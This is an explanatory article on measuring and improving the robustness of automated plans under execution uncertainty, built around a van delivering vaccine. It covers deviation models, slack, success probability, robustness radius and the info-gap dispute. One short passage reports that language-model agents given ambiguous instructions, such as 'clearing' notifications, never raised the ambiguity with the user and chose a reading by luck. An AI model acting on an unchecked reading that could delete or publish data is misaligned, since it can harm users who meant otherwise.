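# Robustness of plans under execution uncertainty: how to measure and improve it

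## What a plan assumes and how execution departs from it

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing and ordering actions in advance to achieve a goal. Engineers use it to time traffic signals, fly drones and move robots around warehouses. Every planning program starts from a description of the initial state, what each action does, how long it takes, and what else will happen in the meantime. The world as described is called the expected world. The real world always differs from it somewhat, and any difference is called a deviation. A robust plan still reaches its goal when deviations occur. No plan works under every conceivable deviation, so a claim of robustness means little without a statement of which deviations it covers.

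### A van, a clinic and two routes

Suppose a van leaves its depot at 9:00 and has 60 minutes to deliver a box of vaccine to a clinic. It can take two routes, which split at a roundabout five minutes from the depot. The ring road takes 40 minutes in all and crosses a river on a lifting bridge, which the van should reach at 9:15. The town route takes 50 minutes and has a fixed bridge and many traffic lights.

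A state is everything the planner records about the world at one moment, such as where the van is, what time it is, how much fuel remains, and whether the bridge is down. An action turns one state into another. Its precondition is what must hold before it can happen, and its effect is what it changes. "Cross the lifting bridge" has the precondition that the van is at the bridge and the bridge is down, and the effect that the van is on the far bank a minute later. The goal is a condition on the final state, here that the clinic has the box by 10:00. A plan is a set of ordered or timed actions chosen beforehand to reach the goal. The executor is whoever or whatever carries out the plan, here the driver.

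Unlike a plan, a policy gives an action for every state the van might be in, so the driver never needs a fixed sequence. The drawback is that a policy can be very large. Twenty yes-or-no facts already make over a million possible states, most of which will never come up.

Let γ(*s*, *a*) be the state that action *a* produces from state *s*. A plan *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ that starts in *s*₀ passes through *s*₁ = γ(*s*₀, *a*₁), *s*₂ = γ(*s*₁, *a*₂) and so on. It is executable if the precondition of each *a*ᵢ holds in the state before it, *s*ᵢ₋₁. It is valid if it is executable and the last state, *s*ₙ, satisfies the goal.

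*An Approach to Quantify Plans Robustness in Real-world Applications* (Percassi, Castellanos-Paez and colleagues, 2025) uses the difference between those two definitions to classify what can happen to a plan when the starting state changes. The plan may stay valid. It may remain executable but miss the goal, as when heavy traffic brings the van to the clinic at 10:08. Or an action may become impossible, as when the bridge is up and the van cannot cross. For some tasks the last outcome never arises. For example, the preconditions for changing the lights at a junction don't include the number of cars waiting, so a signal plan always runs to its end, and only the amount of traffic it clears is uncertain.

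Both of the van's plans are valid if execution goes as expected, but the dispatcher can't tell from validity alone how well either would work otherwise. *Robustness-Based Synthesis for Time Window Temporal Logic Specifications via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2026) makes the same point with robot paths. Two paths met the same specification, but the one the solver had optimised for robustness withstood failures better.

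### Plans that were correct on paper

Describing actions by their preconditions and effects owes much to STRIPS (Nilsson and Fikes, *STRIPS*, 1970), a program developed at the Stanford Research Institute to plan for Shakey, a wheeled robot that pushed boxes between rooms. STRIPS proved that each of its plans would reach the goal, but the proof assumed that actions happened one at a time, that each was effectively instantaneous, and that nothing else changed the world. Fikes and Nilsson (*STRIPS, a retrospective*, 1993) later called these assumptions severe. When Shakey carried out a plan, the state after an action often differed from the one the planner had expected. Fikes (*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, 1971) attributed these differences to operations that fail to do what they should, inaccurate sensor data and errors from mechanical tolerances. Munson (*Robot Planning,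 Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, 1971) built a formal account around the distinction between the external world and the robot's internal model of it. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, 1972) observed that a real robot often has to repeat part of its plan after a failure. The difficulty had hardly come up before because most earlier work on problem solving dealt with chess, puzzles and theorem proving, where a move does exactly what the rules say.

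### Where deviations enter

The most useful way to sort deviations is by the part of the planner's description that turns out to be wrong.

The actual starting state may differ from the one the plan assumes. The van may have a quarter of a tank where the planner assumed a full one, or the driver may leave at 9:10 rather than on time. Fikes worked through an anticipated scenario, not a logged run, in which the robot Shakey has to push three boxes together. The robot's model puts one box in the wrong place, omits another and shows a closed door as open. Deviations can help as well as harm. In this scenario, the misplaced box already stands next to one of the others, so the robot can skip a push.

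Many plans depend on when execution begins. *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World* (2026) computes plans that cover any start time, for agents that do not know theirs in advance. In a railway application, each train keeps such a plan in reserve in case it begins its next stretch late. The starting state can also change while the planner is still computing, a problem that *Generating Optimal Plans in Highly-Dynamic Domains* (2012) addresses for robots in a ball game.

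An action can also turn out differently than planned. The driver misses an exit, or a nurse refuses a box with a torn seal. Errors too small to matter individually can accumulate. In *Shakey the Robot*, Nilsson (1984) describes how the robot's programs raised their estimate of its position error after every movement and took a new picture of a landmark once the estimate exceeded a tolerance.

An action may also succeed but take more time or resources than expected. Lima, Cashmore and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robust Plan Execution with Unexpected Observations* that durations often depend on outside factors that no planning model can include. The same is largely true of fuel and battery use. Slack, the time or resources a plan has beyond what it is expected to need, protects it against such overruns. The van has 20 minutes of slack on the ring road and 10 on the town route.

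Exogenous events are changes that the agent did not cause and cannot prevent, such as a bridge lifting for a ship. STRIPS could not represent them. Whether a departure belongs to this kind or the previous one depends partly on the planner's model. A jam on the ring road is an exogenous event if the model includes other traffic, but a long duration if the model holds only the number 40.

Errors in the model differ from chance failures, though people easily mistake them for bad luck. If the planner's map omits a weight limit on the town bridge and the van is too heavy, trying again tomorrow will not help. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (2011) explains the difference with a robot gripper picking up a ball. Further attempts raise the odds of success if the outcome is a matter of chance, but if the uncertainty comes from a gap in the model, all attempts fail or all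 succeed, because the fact is already settled and the modeller does not know it.

How much retries improve a plan's robustness depends on what an 80 percent chance of success means. If each of the gripper's attempts independently has an 80 percent chance of success, the probability that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 percent. If the 80 percent is instead the modeller's confidence that this gripper can lift this ball at all, three attempts have the same 80 percent chance of success as one.

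The last kind of departure is the misread instruction, where every action may go as planned but the goal is wrong. A dispatcher asks the driver to "drop the box at the clinic", meaning the cold store, and the driver leaves it at reception by 9:40. This kind matters most for language-model agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. *AgentRx* (2026), which sets out a checklist for diagnosing agents' failures, distinguishes cases where the agent misunderstood what the user wanted from cases where the user never supplied enough information, although the two look alike from outside.

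*AgentAbstain* (2026) gives examples of ambiguous instructions. "Finalizing" something could mean saving or sending it, and "clearing" notifications could mean archiving, deleting, publishing or resolving them. Across five such cases, no model pointed out the ambiguity to the user. Sometimes a model happened to pick the less risky reading, which the paper calls "safety-by-luck". The cases were hand-picked, so they don't give a failure rate. But they show why one good run is weak evidence when an instruction is ambiguous, since an agent that never noticed the ambiguity could as easily pick the other reading next time.

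### What exactly is robust

The term "robust plan" may refer to a fixed plan, a plan together with its executor, or an agent that plans as it goes. The van example shows how much these can differ. Suppose the bridge goes up at 9:15, just as the van arrives, and a radio notice at 9:04 gives the length of the closure.

| What faces the deviation | Bridge up for 10 minutes | Bridge up for 30 minutes |
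|---|---|---|
| The ring-road plan, each action at its set minute | Stops at the bridge; not executable | Stops at the bridge; not executable |
| The same plan with a driver who may wait | Arrives 9:50; valid | Arrives 10:10; executable, not valid |
| A driver who hears the notice and may change route at the roundabout | Arrives 9:50 by either route | Arrives 9:50 through town |

The planned route is the same in every row at 9:00. Anyone who reports that "the ring-road plan survives a ten-minute bridge lift" is assuming that the driver is allowed to wait.

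Lima and colleagues take a plan and remove the ordering constraints that record which actions enable which others. Their executor then uses its observations to compute which orderings would still reach the goal, and chooses the one most likely to succeed. It can reorder actions or skip those that outside events have made unnecessary. In one example, robots must switch on a machine before loading an item, but they can skip switching it on if a passer-by has already done so. In simulation, this executor needed to replan less often and used fewer actions.

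*Towards Efficient Anytime Computation and Execution of Decoupled Robustness Envelopes* (2019) reports that an executor that tolerated no variation in action durations completed none of the delivery problems. Executors with more tolerance completed more, and the best results came from one that could detect early that the first order would be late and switch to the second. These executors could also request a new plan from the current state (replanning), so their results depended partly on the planner, and the original plan alone would have done much worse.

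The same holds for language models that follow written plans. *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching* (2026) compared three methods of executing the same plans with the same model. Two established methods, ReAct and Self-Consistency, succeeded on about 69 percent of tasks. The paper's own method, which explores several alternatives where the model is unsure, succeeded on 79.7 percent. Making 10.5 percent of the tool-using steps vaguer, for example by changing "Search for files matching pattern" to "Find relevant files", reduced success to about 65 percent for the two older methods and to 72 percent for the new one.

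The paper takes this as evidence that its method is robust to imprecise plans, but "robust" is ambiguous even when the plans and executors are specified. The claim is fair if robustness means the success rate under vague plans. If it means how little that rate falls when plans become vague, the new method did worst, losing 7.7 points against roughly 4 for the others (and ReAct's drop lies within the reported spread).

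When an agent revises its plan during execution, the original plan is only a starting point. *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (2026) describes a robot system that keeps a list of remaining actions, removes each one as it finishes, and inserts corrections when it detects something unexpected. Unaffected actions can continue while the system works out a correction, so the new steps have to fit a list that may have shortened in the meantime. The success rate of such a system also depends on its sensing, its planning speed and its decisions about when to intervene, so it is a very poor measure of the first plan's quality. A system that plans poorly but detects problems quickly may succeed more often than one that plans carefully but doesn't monitor execution.

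### How small is a small deviation

A plan is usually called robust if it tolerates small deviations. A toy example from Percassi and colleagues shows how imprecise the word is. A car has to come to rest between 99 and 101 units down a straight road. One plan takes 25 time units, and another takes 17 by accelerating and braking more often. Both are valid if conditions are as expected. Percassi and colleagues then drew the car's acceleration strength and air drag at random from a band around their assumed values, 1,000 times for each width of band.

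With errors of up to 1 percent, the 95 percent interval for the chance of success was 99 to 100 percent for the slow plan and 54 to 60 percent for the fast plan. With errors of up to 5 percent, the intervals fell to 18 to 22 percent for the slow plan and 9 to 12 percent for the fast plan. With errors of up to 10 percent, neither plan had much more than a 10 percent chance of success.

A 5 percent error is enough to ruin both plans. The slow plan's figures are about what the goal alone would predict. That plan largely keeps the car below the speed at which drag sets in, so the distance covered is roughly proportional to the strength of acceleration, and the goal allows an error of 1 percent either way. If errors are drawn from a band of plus or minus 5 percent, about one in five falls within that tolerance. If the band is twice as wide, about one in ten does. Whether an error is large depends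 on how much the plan can absorb. A ten-minute delay, for example, uses half the slack on the ring road and all of it on the town route.

The direction of a deviation matters as well as its size. In *Generating Optimal Plans in Highly-Dynamic Domains*, a ball that rolls 10 centimetres away from the robot may spoil the plan, because the robot could lose the ball on its first turn. If the ball rolls closer, the plan still works and the robot should ignore the change. Fikes and Nilsson had similarly noticed with Shakey that the actual state rarely matched the planned one exactly and did not need to, because most differences were irrelevant to the rest of the plan. Measuring only distance from the expected state therefore makes many harmless differences look large.

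A deviation can also be "small" in the sense of being rare. A bridge that fails once in five years is a negligible risk on any given morning, but its failure causes a very large deviation. Slack handles small delays better than rare, large ones. *From Real-Time Planning to Reliable Execution* (2026), on fleets of industrial robots, notes that methods which reserve spare time can absorb delays up to a fixed bound, become more conservative as the bound rises, and generally cannot cope with an occasional crash or very long delay.

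The distance between a plan's final state and its goal needs its own measure. Percassi and colleagues require only that this measure never be negative and that it be zero exactly when the goal holds; the rest depends on the task. For traffic signals, they combine the amounts by which vehicle counts break their limits. For a robot arm, they add up the angles by which an object's links fall short of the goal. For the van, the obvious measure is minutes after 10:00. This works well if the clinic will take the box at any time before noon, but badly if someone locks the vaccine fridge at 10:00 and leaves.

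## Stating which deviations the plan must survive

A deviation model is a written statement of the deviations a plan must withstand. It can be as short as "any delay of up to ten minutes" or as long as a table of probabilities. To write one, the planner lists what the plan relies on, works out what could change each item, puts a range or a probability on each change, and records what the model leaves out.

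### Building the model

The surest way to find what a plan relies on is to work backwards from the goal, which planning researchers call regression. Regression takes a condition that must hold after an action and finds the condition that must hold before that action. Repeating this for each earlier action leads back to the start of the plan.

Fritz and McIlraith (2009), in *Computing Robust Plans in Continuous Domains*, apply regression to an agent that drives between markets and buys goods. In one example, the agent has 14 units of money and wants an item that costs 10. Before buying it, the agent carries out one action that costs 3 and another that takes time, during which the price drifts. The agent can buy the item if the drifted price is below the money it has left. Working back to the start of the plan, this means the drifted price must be below 14 − 3, or 11. If that price follows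 a normal distribution with mean 10 and variance 2, the condition holds with a probability of 76 percent. Only the price needs a probability distribution, because the condition contains no other uncertain quantity.

The van on the ring road must get the box to the clinic by 10:00. Whether it does depends on when it leaves, how long it drives and how long it waits at the bridge. The box must also be on board, and the van must have enough fuel. The deviations to consider don't include delays at the traffic lights in town, however unreliable the lights are, because the planned route doesn't pass them.

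The dispatcher then needs to identify what could upset each item. Possible causes to check are a wrong starting state, a failed action, an overrun, an outside event, a mistake in the map or a misread instruction. Suppose the result is this model, for a driver who may wait at the bridge but may not change route.

| What the plan relies on | What could change it | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
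| Leaving at 9:00 | Slow loading | 0 to 5 minutes late | Depot log |
| 40 minutes of driving | Traffic | 0 to 9 minutes over | Log of earlier runs |
| Bridge down when the van arrives | A ship | 0 to 10 minutes' wait | Bridge-keeper's estimate |
| Enough fuel, box on board, no breakdown | Many things | Left out | Driver checks fuel and box before leaving; nobody has figures for breakdowns |

Logs are the best source for frequent events, but they can be misleading. If drivers who hear of a jam turn off through town, the log of ring-road runs will omit the worst mornings. Rare events may also be missing by chance. Even if the bridge was down on all 200 logged mornings, the chance of finding it up on a given morning could be as high as 1.5 percent, because at that rate it would still be down on all 200 mornings about one time in twenty. Where there is no log, somebody has to guess, and labeling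 the number as a guess helps later users know which numbers to replace first.

People tend to skip the last row of the table. Fox, Howey and Long (2005) set a good example in *Exploration of the Robustness of Plans*. They vary the times of actions and the measured values of continuously changing quantities, such as the water level in a filling bath, but treat quantities that change in whole units as exact. They also assume that the planner's model contains no chaotic processes, and suggest handling the weather only coarsely, well enough to choose clothes for a holiday but not to rely on an exact temperature at an exact hour. A reader who knows these exclusions can see when they don't fit the task. Deviations that nobody thought of are a harder problem, because they won't be in any list of exclusions either.

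### A set, a distribution or an adversary

The van's table describes a set of possibilities, and the plan passes only if it survives every combination within the ranges. Specifying a set requires only the limits, but one far-fetched combination can make a good plan fail. The ring-road plan has 20 minutes of slack, which covers any two of the delays at full length, but it fails because all three total 24 minutes.

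A probability distribution also specifies how likely each possibility is. If each delay independently occurs at full length on one morning in ten and otherwise not at all, all three occur on one morning in a thousand. The plan fails only on those mornings, so its success probability is 99.9 percent, even though it failed against the set.

That answer requires much more information, because the modeller needs frequencies, the shape of each distribution, and how the items vary together. In one of Fritz and McIlraith's test settings, a drive can take longer than its nominal time but never less, and the price at the next market becomes less certain the longer the drive takes. Brooks et al. (2015) argue that the effort is worthwhile in scheduling, because measures of a schedule's flexibility leave out what people know about how delays arise, such as how long a robot tends to take between two places.

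An adversary is an imagined opponent who picks deviations to make the plan fail. Defining one requires no probabilities, only rules for what the opponent may change, by how much and when, and what the opponent knows by then. For a fixed plan, testing against an opponent limited to the ranges in the table gives the same result as testing against the set, because the plan never reacts and the opponent therefore gains nothing by waiting.

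Once the executor has choices, the timing of a deviation matters even if the set of possible deviations stays the same. Suppose exactly one of the van's two roads will close, and the driver may now choose between them at the roundabout. If the closure comes before 9:05 and the radio reports it, the driver takes the other road and arrives on time. If the opponent can wait until the van has passed the roundabout, it closes whichever road the driver took.

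In *Robust Controller Synthesis in Timed Büchi Automata*, Busatto-Gaston, Monmege and colleagues study a controller that must keep repeating an acceptable cycle of behaviour indefinitely while an adversarial environment disturbs its timing. An adversary is a natural model of a thief or a hacker. It is usually too pessimistic a model of traffic, but it can still be sensible when nobody knows the odds and failure would be serious. Chrpa and Karpas (2024), in *On Verifying and Generating Robust Plans for Planning Tasks with Exogenous Events*, point out that outside events may make the goal permanently unreachable or damage the robot.

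A single model can combine these forms. If the dispatcher trusts the logs for loading and traffic but doesn't know how often the bridge lifts, the bridge delay can stay a range while the other two delays get probabilities. In the worst case, the van waits the full ten minutes at the bridge every morning. It then misses the deadline only when the other two delays both occur, which is one morning in a hundred if they are independent. The dispatcher can then say that the plan succeeds with at least 99 percent probability for any bridge wait of up to ten minutes, without inventing a frequency for the lifts.

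### What counts as near depends on the executor

Many deviation models set a maximum distance from what the planner expected, such as five minutes or 2 percent, and the plan must survive everything within it. *Robust timed automata* (Gupta, Henzinger and Jagadeesan, 1997) makes this idea precise for timed automata, which are mathematical models of systems governed by clocks. It defines a robust automaton as one that, if it accepts a course of events, also accepts the neighbouring ones. A course of events can be correct in theory but so close to incorrect ones that no physical system could reliably follow it.

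Fox, Howey and Long applied this idea to plans. Their tube around a plan contains every version of it in which no action is more than a fixed amount early or late. They shift the action times at random within the tube and check what proportion of the resulting plans are still valid. Unlike Gupta and colleagues' definition, this proportion takes into account how unlikely the invalid neighbours are.

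The right shape for the tube depends on how the executor behaves. Suppose ten jobs run in a row, each planned to last five minutes but liable to take up to a minute longer. If the planner leaves a one-minute gap after every job and the executor starts each job at its planned time, every job starts on time. If the planner leaves no gaps and the executor starts each job when the previous one ends, the tenth may start up to nine minutes late. A one-minute tube around the planned start times covers every run by the first executor but misses many runs by the second. The same tube would be needlessly wide for a machine that keeps time to the millisecond.

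Even very small timing deviations can make a plan fail. Fox, Howey and Long tested a plan for flying passengers between cities that a program had produced for a 2002 planning competition. The competition's rules required a gap of at least 0.001 time units between actions that could interfere, and the program packed the actions as tightly as the rules allowed. When the researchers let start times and durations each vary by up to 0.001, only about 43 percent of the 1,000 resulting versions of the plan were valid. In many of the failures, the plane took off before a passenger had finished boarding.

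The gap of 0.001 covers variations only up to a third of its size. Boarding can both start late and take too long, so its end can slip by twice the permitted variation while take-off moves earlier by once that amount. Half the gap, 0.0005, would be a safe limit only if the end of boarding could slip by no more than the permitted variation. At 0.0004, about 1.4 percent of the shifted plans failed. These limits assume an executor that starts each action at a set time, whether or not the previous one has finished. A crew that waits for the door to close before taking off would not leave the passenger behind at any of these settings, though it might run late.

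What a time window means also depends on what the executor controls. "Leave between 9:00 and 9:10" may mean that the driver can choose any moment in that window, or that loading will finish at some moment in it that nobody controls. If the driver chooses, the plan needs only one departure time that works; otherwise, every departure time in the window has to work. Fox, Howey and Long note that planning researchers had not always been clear about which they meant. The difference matters because a planner can narrow the window if the driver chooses the time, but not if the time is uncertain.

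They do not vary the timing of outside events, such as a dropped ball hitting the floor. Their variations represent an executor's limited precision, and they consider the ball's own fluctuations far too small to matter by comparison. They concede that events representing another agent's reaction are different. A keeper operates the lifting bridge, so the van's model should include variation in the bridge's timing.

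### When the planner's own model may be wrong

Ranges and distances work well for quantities such as minutes and litres. They help little when the planner's description of an action may be wrong, because an action either has a given precondition or it doesn't. Such errors are common, and *Robust planning with incomplete domain models* (Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) describes writing these descriptions as laborious and error-prone. But the modeller often knows which parts of a description are doubtful, even without knowing the correct version.

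*Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, by Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, turns that knowledge into a measure. Besides its known preconditions and effects, each action gets a list of possible preconditions, which are facts it might need, and possible effects, which are facts it might make true or false. For the gripper that may be unable to lift heavy balls, "the ball is light" is a possible precondition of picking up. If the modeller also doesn't know whether the gripper is clean, "the ball is dirty" is a possible effect.

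Each entry has a weight between 0 and 1, the modeller's estimate of the probability that it is real. Entries without an estimate get ½ by convention. The method assumes that any fact missing from an action's lists neither affects the action nor changes because of it.

Settling every entry one way or the other gives a complete model. Two entries give four complete models, and *K* entries give 2*ᴷ*. If the entries are independent, the probability of a complete model is a product with one factor for each entry: its weight *w* if the entry is real in that model, and 1 − *w* if it isn't. The robustness of a plan π is the total probability of the complete models in which it reaches the goal:

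R(π) = Σ Pr(*D*ᵢ), summed over every complete model *D*ᵢ in which π succeeds.

The paper gives a small example with three facts, *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃. At the start only *p*₂ is true, and the goal is to make *p*₃ true. Action *a*₁ makes *p*₂ and *p*₃ true but may need *p*₁. Action *a*₂ needs *p*₂, may make *p*₃ true and may make *p*₁ false. The plan is *a*₁ followed by *a*₂. Each of the three uncertain conditions either holds or doesn't, which gives eight complete models. Whether *a*₂ makes *p*₁ false doesn't affect the goal, so the eight models form four pairs that differ only in that condition.

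| Does *a*₁ need *p*₁? | Does *a*₂ make *p*₃ true? | What happens | Probability, all weights ½ | Probability, first weight 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | *a*₁ achieves the goal | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| No | No | *a*₁ achieves the goal | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Yes | Yes | *a*₁ does nothing; *a*₂ achieves the goal | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Yes | No | *a*₁ does nothing; the plan fails | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The plan succeeds in six of the eight models, so its robustness is 0.75 if all eight are equally likely. If the modeller is instead 90 percent sure that *a*₁ needs *p*₁, that estimate alone lowers the same plan's robustness to 0.55.

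The third row assumes that an action whose precondition is false has no effect and the executor carries on, whereas in most planning such an action makes the plan fail. Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do adopted this rule because otherwise a backup action could never make up for a failed one. Under the usual rule, the third row becomes a failure, and the plan's robustness is 0.5 with equal weights and only 0.1 with the 0.9 weight. Their rule suits a robot that finds it can't lift a ball and moves on, but it is too lenient for one that drops the ball and breaks it, because that failure changes the state.

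The paper counts a plan as valid if it works in at least one complete model, which is a very weak requirement when there may be millions of them. Computing a plan's robustness is much harder than checking its validity in a single model. Twenty uncertain entries give over a million complete models, and the paper proves that computing robustness is #P-complete even when all the models are equally likely. This means it is among the hardest problems of counting solutions and at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

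If a company sends a plan with a score of ¾ to a hundred identical robots in identical conditions, it should expect either a hundred successes or a hundred failures, with three-to-one odds in favor of success. The facts that decide the outcome are already settled, as with the gripper's repeated attempts, so the score also does not mean that three deliveries in four will succeed.

### Deviations that come together

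The hundred robots are an extreme case of dependence, which can greatly change a plan's probability of success even when every individual risk stays the same. Suppose a plan has ten steps that must all succeed, each with a 1 percent chance of failure. If the failures are independent, the plan succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4 percent. If the steps all fail together because they share one cause, it succeeds 99 percent of the time. The lowest possible probability is 90 percent, which occurs when no two steps ever fail in the same run, so assuming independence is close to assuming the worst case for a chain of steps like this one.

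The same assumption of independence is dangerous when a plan relies on backups. The van misses its deadline only if slow loading, traffic and the bridge all delay it on the same morning, which would happen one morning in a thousand if the delays were independent. But a storm could slow the loading, fill the roads and send boats upriver for shelter. If the three delays always occur together, the van is late one morning in ten, and the success probability drops from 99.9 to 90 percent.

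Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do included this problem in one of their experiments. Robots load heavy containers onto trucks, and there is a 70 percent chance that a given manufacturer's robots can't do it. The fault affects either all of a manufacturer's robots or none of them. With robots from *k* manufacturers, the chance that at least one can load is 1 − 0.7*ᵏ*, which is 83 percent for five manufacturers but only 30 percent for one, however many robots it supplies.

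According to Fritz and McIlraith, the probabilities of several conditions can safely be multiplied only if the conditions share no uncertain quantity. In their example, *X* is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and *Y* is normally distributed with mean *X* and variance 2. The chance that *X* exceeds 2 is about 2.3 percent, and the chance that *Y* exceeds 5 is about 0.2 percent. Multiplying these gives a chance of about 1 in 23,000 that both happen, but the correct figure is about 1 in 1,200 because *Y* tends to be higher when *X* is high.

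Modellers often leave out dependence because describing it takes effort. Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do considered networks of linked probabilities for their uncertain entries, but judged that these would demand too much extra knowledge from the modeller. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) describes a method that gives weights to whole candidate models, which allows for dependence because two gaps that go together can appear in the same candidate.

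For the van, adding a line to the table for the shared cause is enough. Suppose a storm comes one morning in twenty and always brings all three delays. On other mornings the delays are independent, each with a chance of about 5 percent, so each still occurs one morning in ten overall. The success probability is 95 percent, and nearly all the failures happen on stormy mornings. A better log of loading times would barely change that figure, but with a weather forecast the dispatcher would know which mornings to worry about.

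## Choosing a measure of robustness

The dispatcher also needs a way to score plans against the deviation model. Several scores are in common use, and the choice of score can change which of two plans ranks higher.

For example, suppose the van's travel times are normally distributed around the planned 50 minutes in town and 40 minutes on the ring road, with standard deviations of 4 and 12 minutes respectively. The town times vary less because delays at the many traffic lights tend to even out.

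### Success probability, with and without a tolerance

The success probability of a plan π is the chance that it reaches its goal under the deviation model:

R(π) = Pr(π reaches the goal).

The 60-minute limit is 2.5 standard deviations above the town route's average, so the route succeeds 99.4 percent of the time. The limit is only 1.67 standard deviations above the ring road's average, so the ring road succeeds 95.2 percent of the time.

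The probability that a plan succeeds is the easiest score to explain and to combine with costs. An agent's pass rate on a set of test tasks is the same kind of score. Calculating a plan's success probability requires the full probability distribution of deviations, including how they are correlated. The score also counts every failure alike, so it does not reflect that when the van is late, it is late by an average of 1.3 minutes in town and 5 minutes on the ring road.

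If near misses are acceptable, the score can allow for them. Percassi and colleagues define *B*-robustness as the chance that the plan ends within a distance *B* of the goal:

R(π, *B*) = Pr(*d*(*s*ₙ) ≤ *B*),

where *d*(*s*ₙ) is the distance between the final state and the goal. With *B* = 0 this is the ordinary success probability. If the clinic will wait five minutes, the ring road's score rises to 98.1 percent. The definition also works in reverse. The dispatcher can fix a target, such as 99 percent, and look for the smallest tolerance that meets it, usually by simulation. The town route needs no tolerance to reach 99 percent, and the ring road needs about 8 minutes.

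The hard part is choosing the distance. For traffic signals, Percassi and colleagues square each shortfall or excess in the vehicle counts, add the squares and take the square root. A plan that falls 5 vehicles short on one road therefore gets the same score as one that falls 3 short on one road and 4 short on another. A distance can also be too coarse to separate plans. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) compares several measures of how well a vehicle's path meets a lane-keeping rule. Under "space robustness", a standard measure of the margin by which a path meets or breaks a rule, all the sampled paths that turned back towards the lane at one moment had the same score. Other measures, which also account for how long or how badly a path breaks the rule, did separate them.

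### Slack

Slack needs no probabilities, only planned times and a deadline. Schedulers distinguish two kinds. The total slack of an action *j* is how late it can start without the whole plan missing its deadline:

total slack = (latest start of *j*) − (planned start of *j*).

Its free slack is how late it can start without delaying any action that follows:

free slack = (earliest planned start among the actions that directly follow *j*) − (planned start of *j*) − (expected duration of *j*).

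Suppose loading the van starts at 8:45 and takes 10 minutes, and the ring-road drive starts at 9:00. Loading has 5 minutes of free slack, because it ends 5 minutes before the drive starts. It has 25 minutes of total slack, because the drive could start 20 minutes late. Adding the total slacks of loading and driving gives 45 minutes, which counts the same 20 minutes twice.

In *Robust Parallel Machine Scheduling*, Loman, Pascual and colleagues (2025) tested how well such sums predict the way a schedule performs in simulation. They took 24 scheduling problems with 30 to 100 jobs each, made 970 schedules for each problem, and simulated every schedule 1,000 times with random job durations. They then checked whether each of 19 robustness measures ranked the schedules in the same order as the simulations did.

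The best predictors of finishing by the deadline were the sum of total slacks, the smallest total slack, and an estimate of the success probability that treats all times as normally distributed. The sum of free slacks was a poor predictor. One reason may be that no job in these simulations could start before its planned time, so a gap between two jobs protects the later one but also pushes it towards the deadline. The number of jobs with any free slack was nearly useless as a predictor, because all but 10 of the 970 schedules had a gap after every job.

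The results changed when the aim was for each job to start on time, as it must if a crew is booked for a particular shift. For this aim, one of the better measures was the sum of free slacks, with each slack capped at the delay the job might plausibly cause so that any excess didn't raise the score. Loman and colleagues also cite a 2009 comparison by Canon and Jeannot in which the sum of total slacks was at most weakly related to the other measures, so its good results may not hold for every kind of schedule.

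Slack does not account for how likely different delays are. Brooks, Reed and colleagues (2015), in *Robustness in Probabilistic Temporal Planning*, timed small robots moving forward one unit of distance. A plan that allowed between 5.5 and 7.5 seconds for the move would succeed 91.7 percent of the time. A window of 7.5 to 11.5 seconds is twice as long, but a plan that used it would succeed only 6 percent of the time, because the robots nearly always arrived too early.

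### The robustness radius

The robustness radius is the largest size of deviation below which the plan always succeeds:

ρ(π) = the largest *r* such that π reaches the goal under every deviation smaller than *r*.

For a single drive measured in minutes, the radius is the slack. The two can differ when a plan has several actions. Loading can run 25 minutes over if the drive goes as expected, and the drive can run 20 minutes over if loading goes as expected. If both run 15 minutes over, the van arrives late, at 10:05. If we let every action run over by up to *r* minutes, this plan's radius is 12.5 minutes.

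Calculating a radius requires an expected case and a scale for measuring deviations from it. The choice of scale can change which plan ranks as more robust. The ring road has the larger radius in minutes (20, against 10 for the town route) and as a share of expected travel time (50 percent against 20). In standard deviations, the town route has the larger radius (2.5 against 1.67). Only this last scale accounts for ten-minute delays being common on the ring road and rare in town.

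Info-gap decision theory is the best-known attempt to base decisions on such a radius. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed it for cases where nobody can supply probabilities. It starts from a best estimate *ũ* of whatever is uncertain and surrounds it with a family of nested sets *U*(*h*, *ũ*), which grow as the "horizon of uncertainty" *h* grows. The decision-maker names the worst acceptable result, *R*c. The robustness of a decision *d* is then

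*ĥ*(*d*, *R*c) = the largest *h* such that *R*(*d*, *u*) ≥ *R*c for every *u* in *U*(*h*, *ũ*),

where *R*(*d*, *u*) is the result of the decision if the true value is *u*. The rule is to choose the decision with the largest *ĥ*.

Suppose the dispatcher has no distribution for either route, but finds a 12-minute error on the ring road about as believable as a 4-minute error in town. At horizon *h*, the worst travel time is then 50 + 4*h* minutes in town and 40 + 12*h* on the ring road. With 60 minutes allowed, the town route has a robustness of 2.5 and the ring road 1.67. With 52 minutes allowed, the town route has 0.5 and the ring road 1. The preference reverses at 55 minutes. If the clinic allows only 40 minutes, the expected time on the ring road, that route has zero robustness because any delay would exceed the limit. Slides from the Technion (2017) show the same pattern in the time a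 system takes to recover from a failure. Promising a faster recovery always reduces robustness, which reaches zero at the predicted recovery time.

Info-gap resembles the older maximin rule, which chooses the option with the best worst case, but the dispatcher fixes the maximum allowed travel time instead of the horizon. With 60 minutes allowed, info-gap picks the town route. At a horizon of *h* = 1, maximin picks the ring road, because its worst travel time is 52 minutes, compared with 54 in town.

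### The dispute over info-gap

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has been the theory's most persistent critic. According to *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory*, its robustness model is a simple case of maximin and equivalent to the "radius of stability". Sniedovich (2014), in *Response to burgman and regan*, dates that radius to around 1960 and concludes that info-gap did not fill a gap in existing methods. Ben-Haim (2010) grants that anyone can describe an info-gap choice as a maximin choice by assuming a suitable horizon, but argues that a real decision-maker can't adjust a belief about the horizon to make the answer come out right. A dispatcher can use the radius under either name, so the disagreement about novelty matters little for that purpose.

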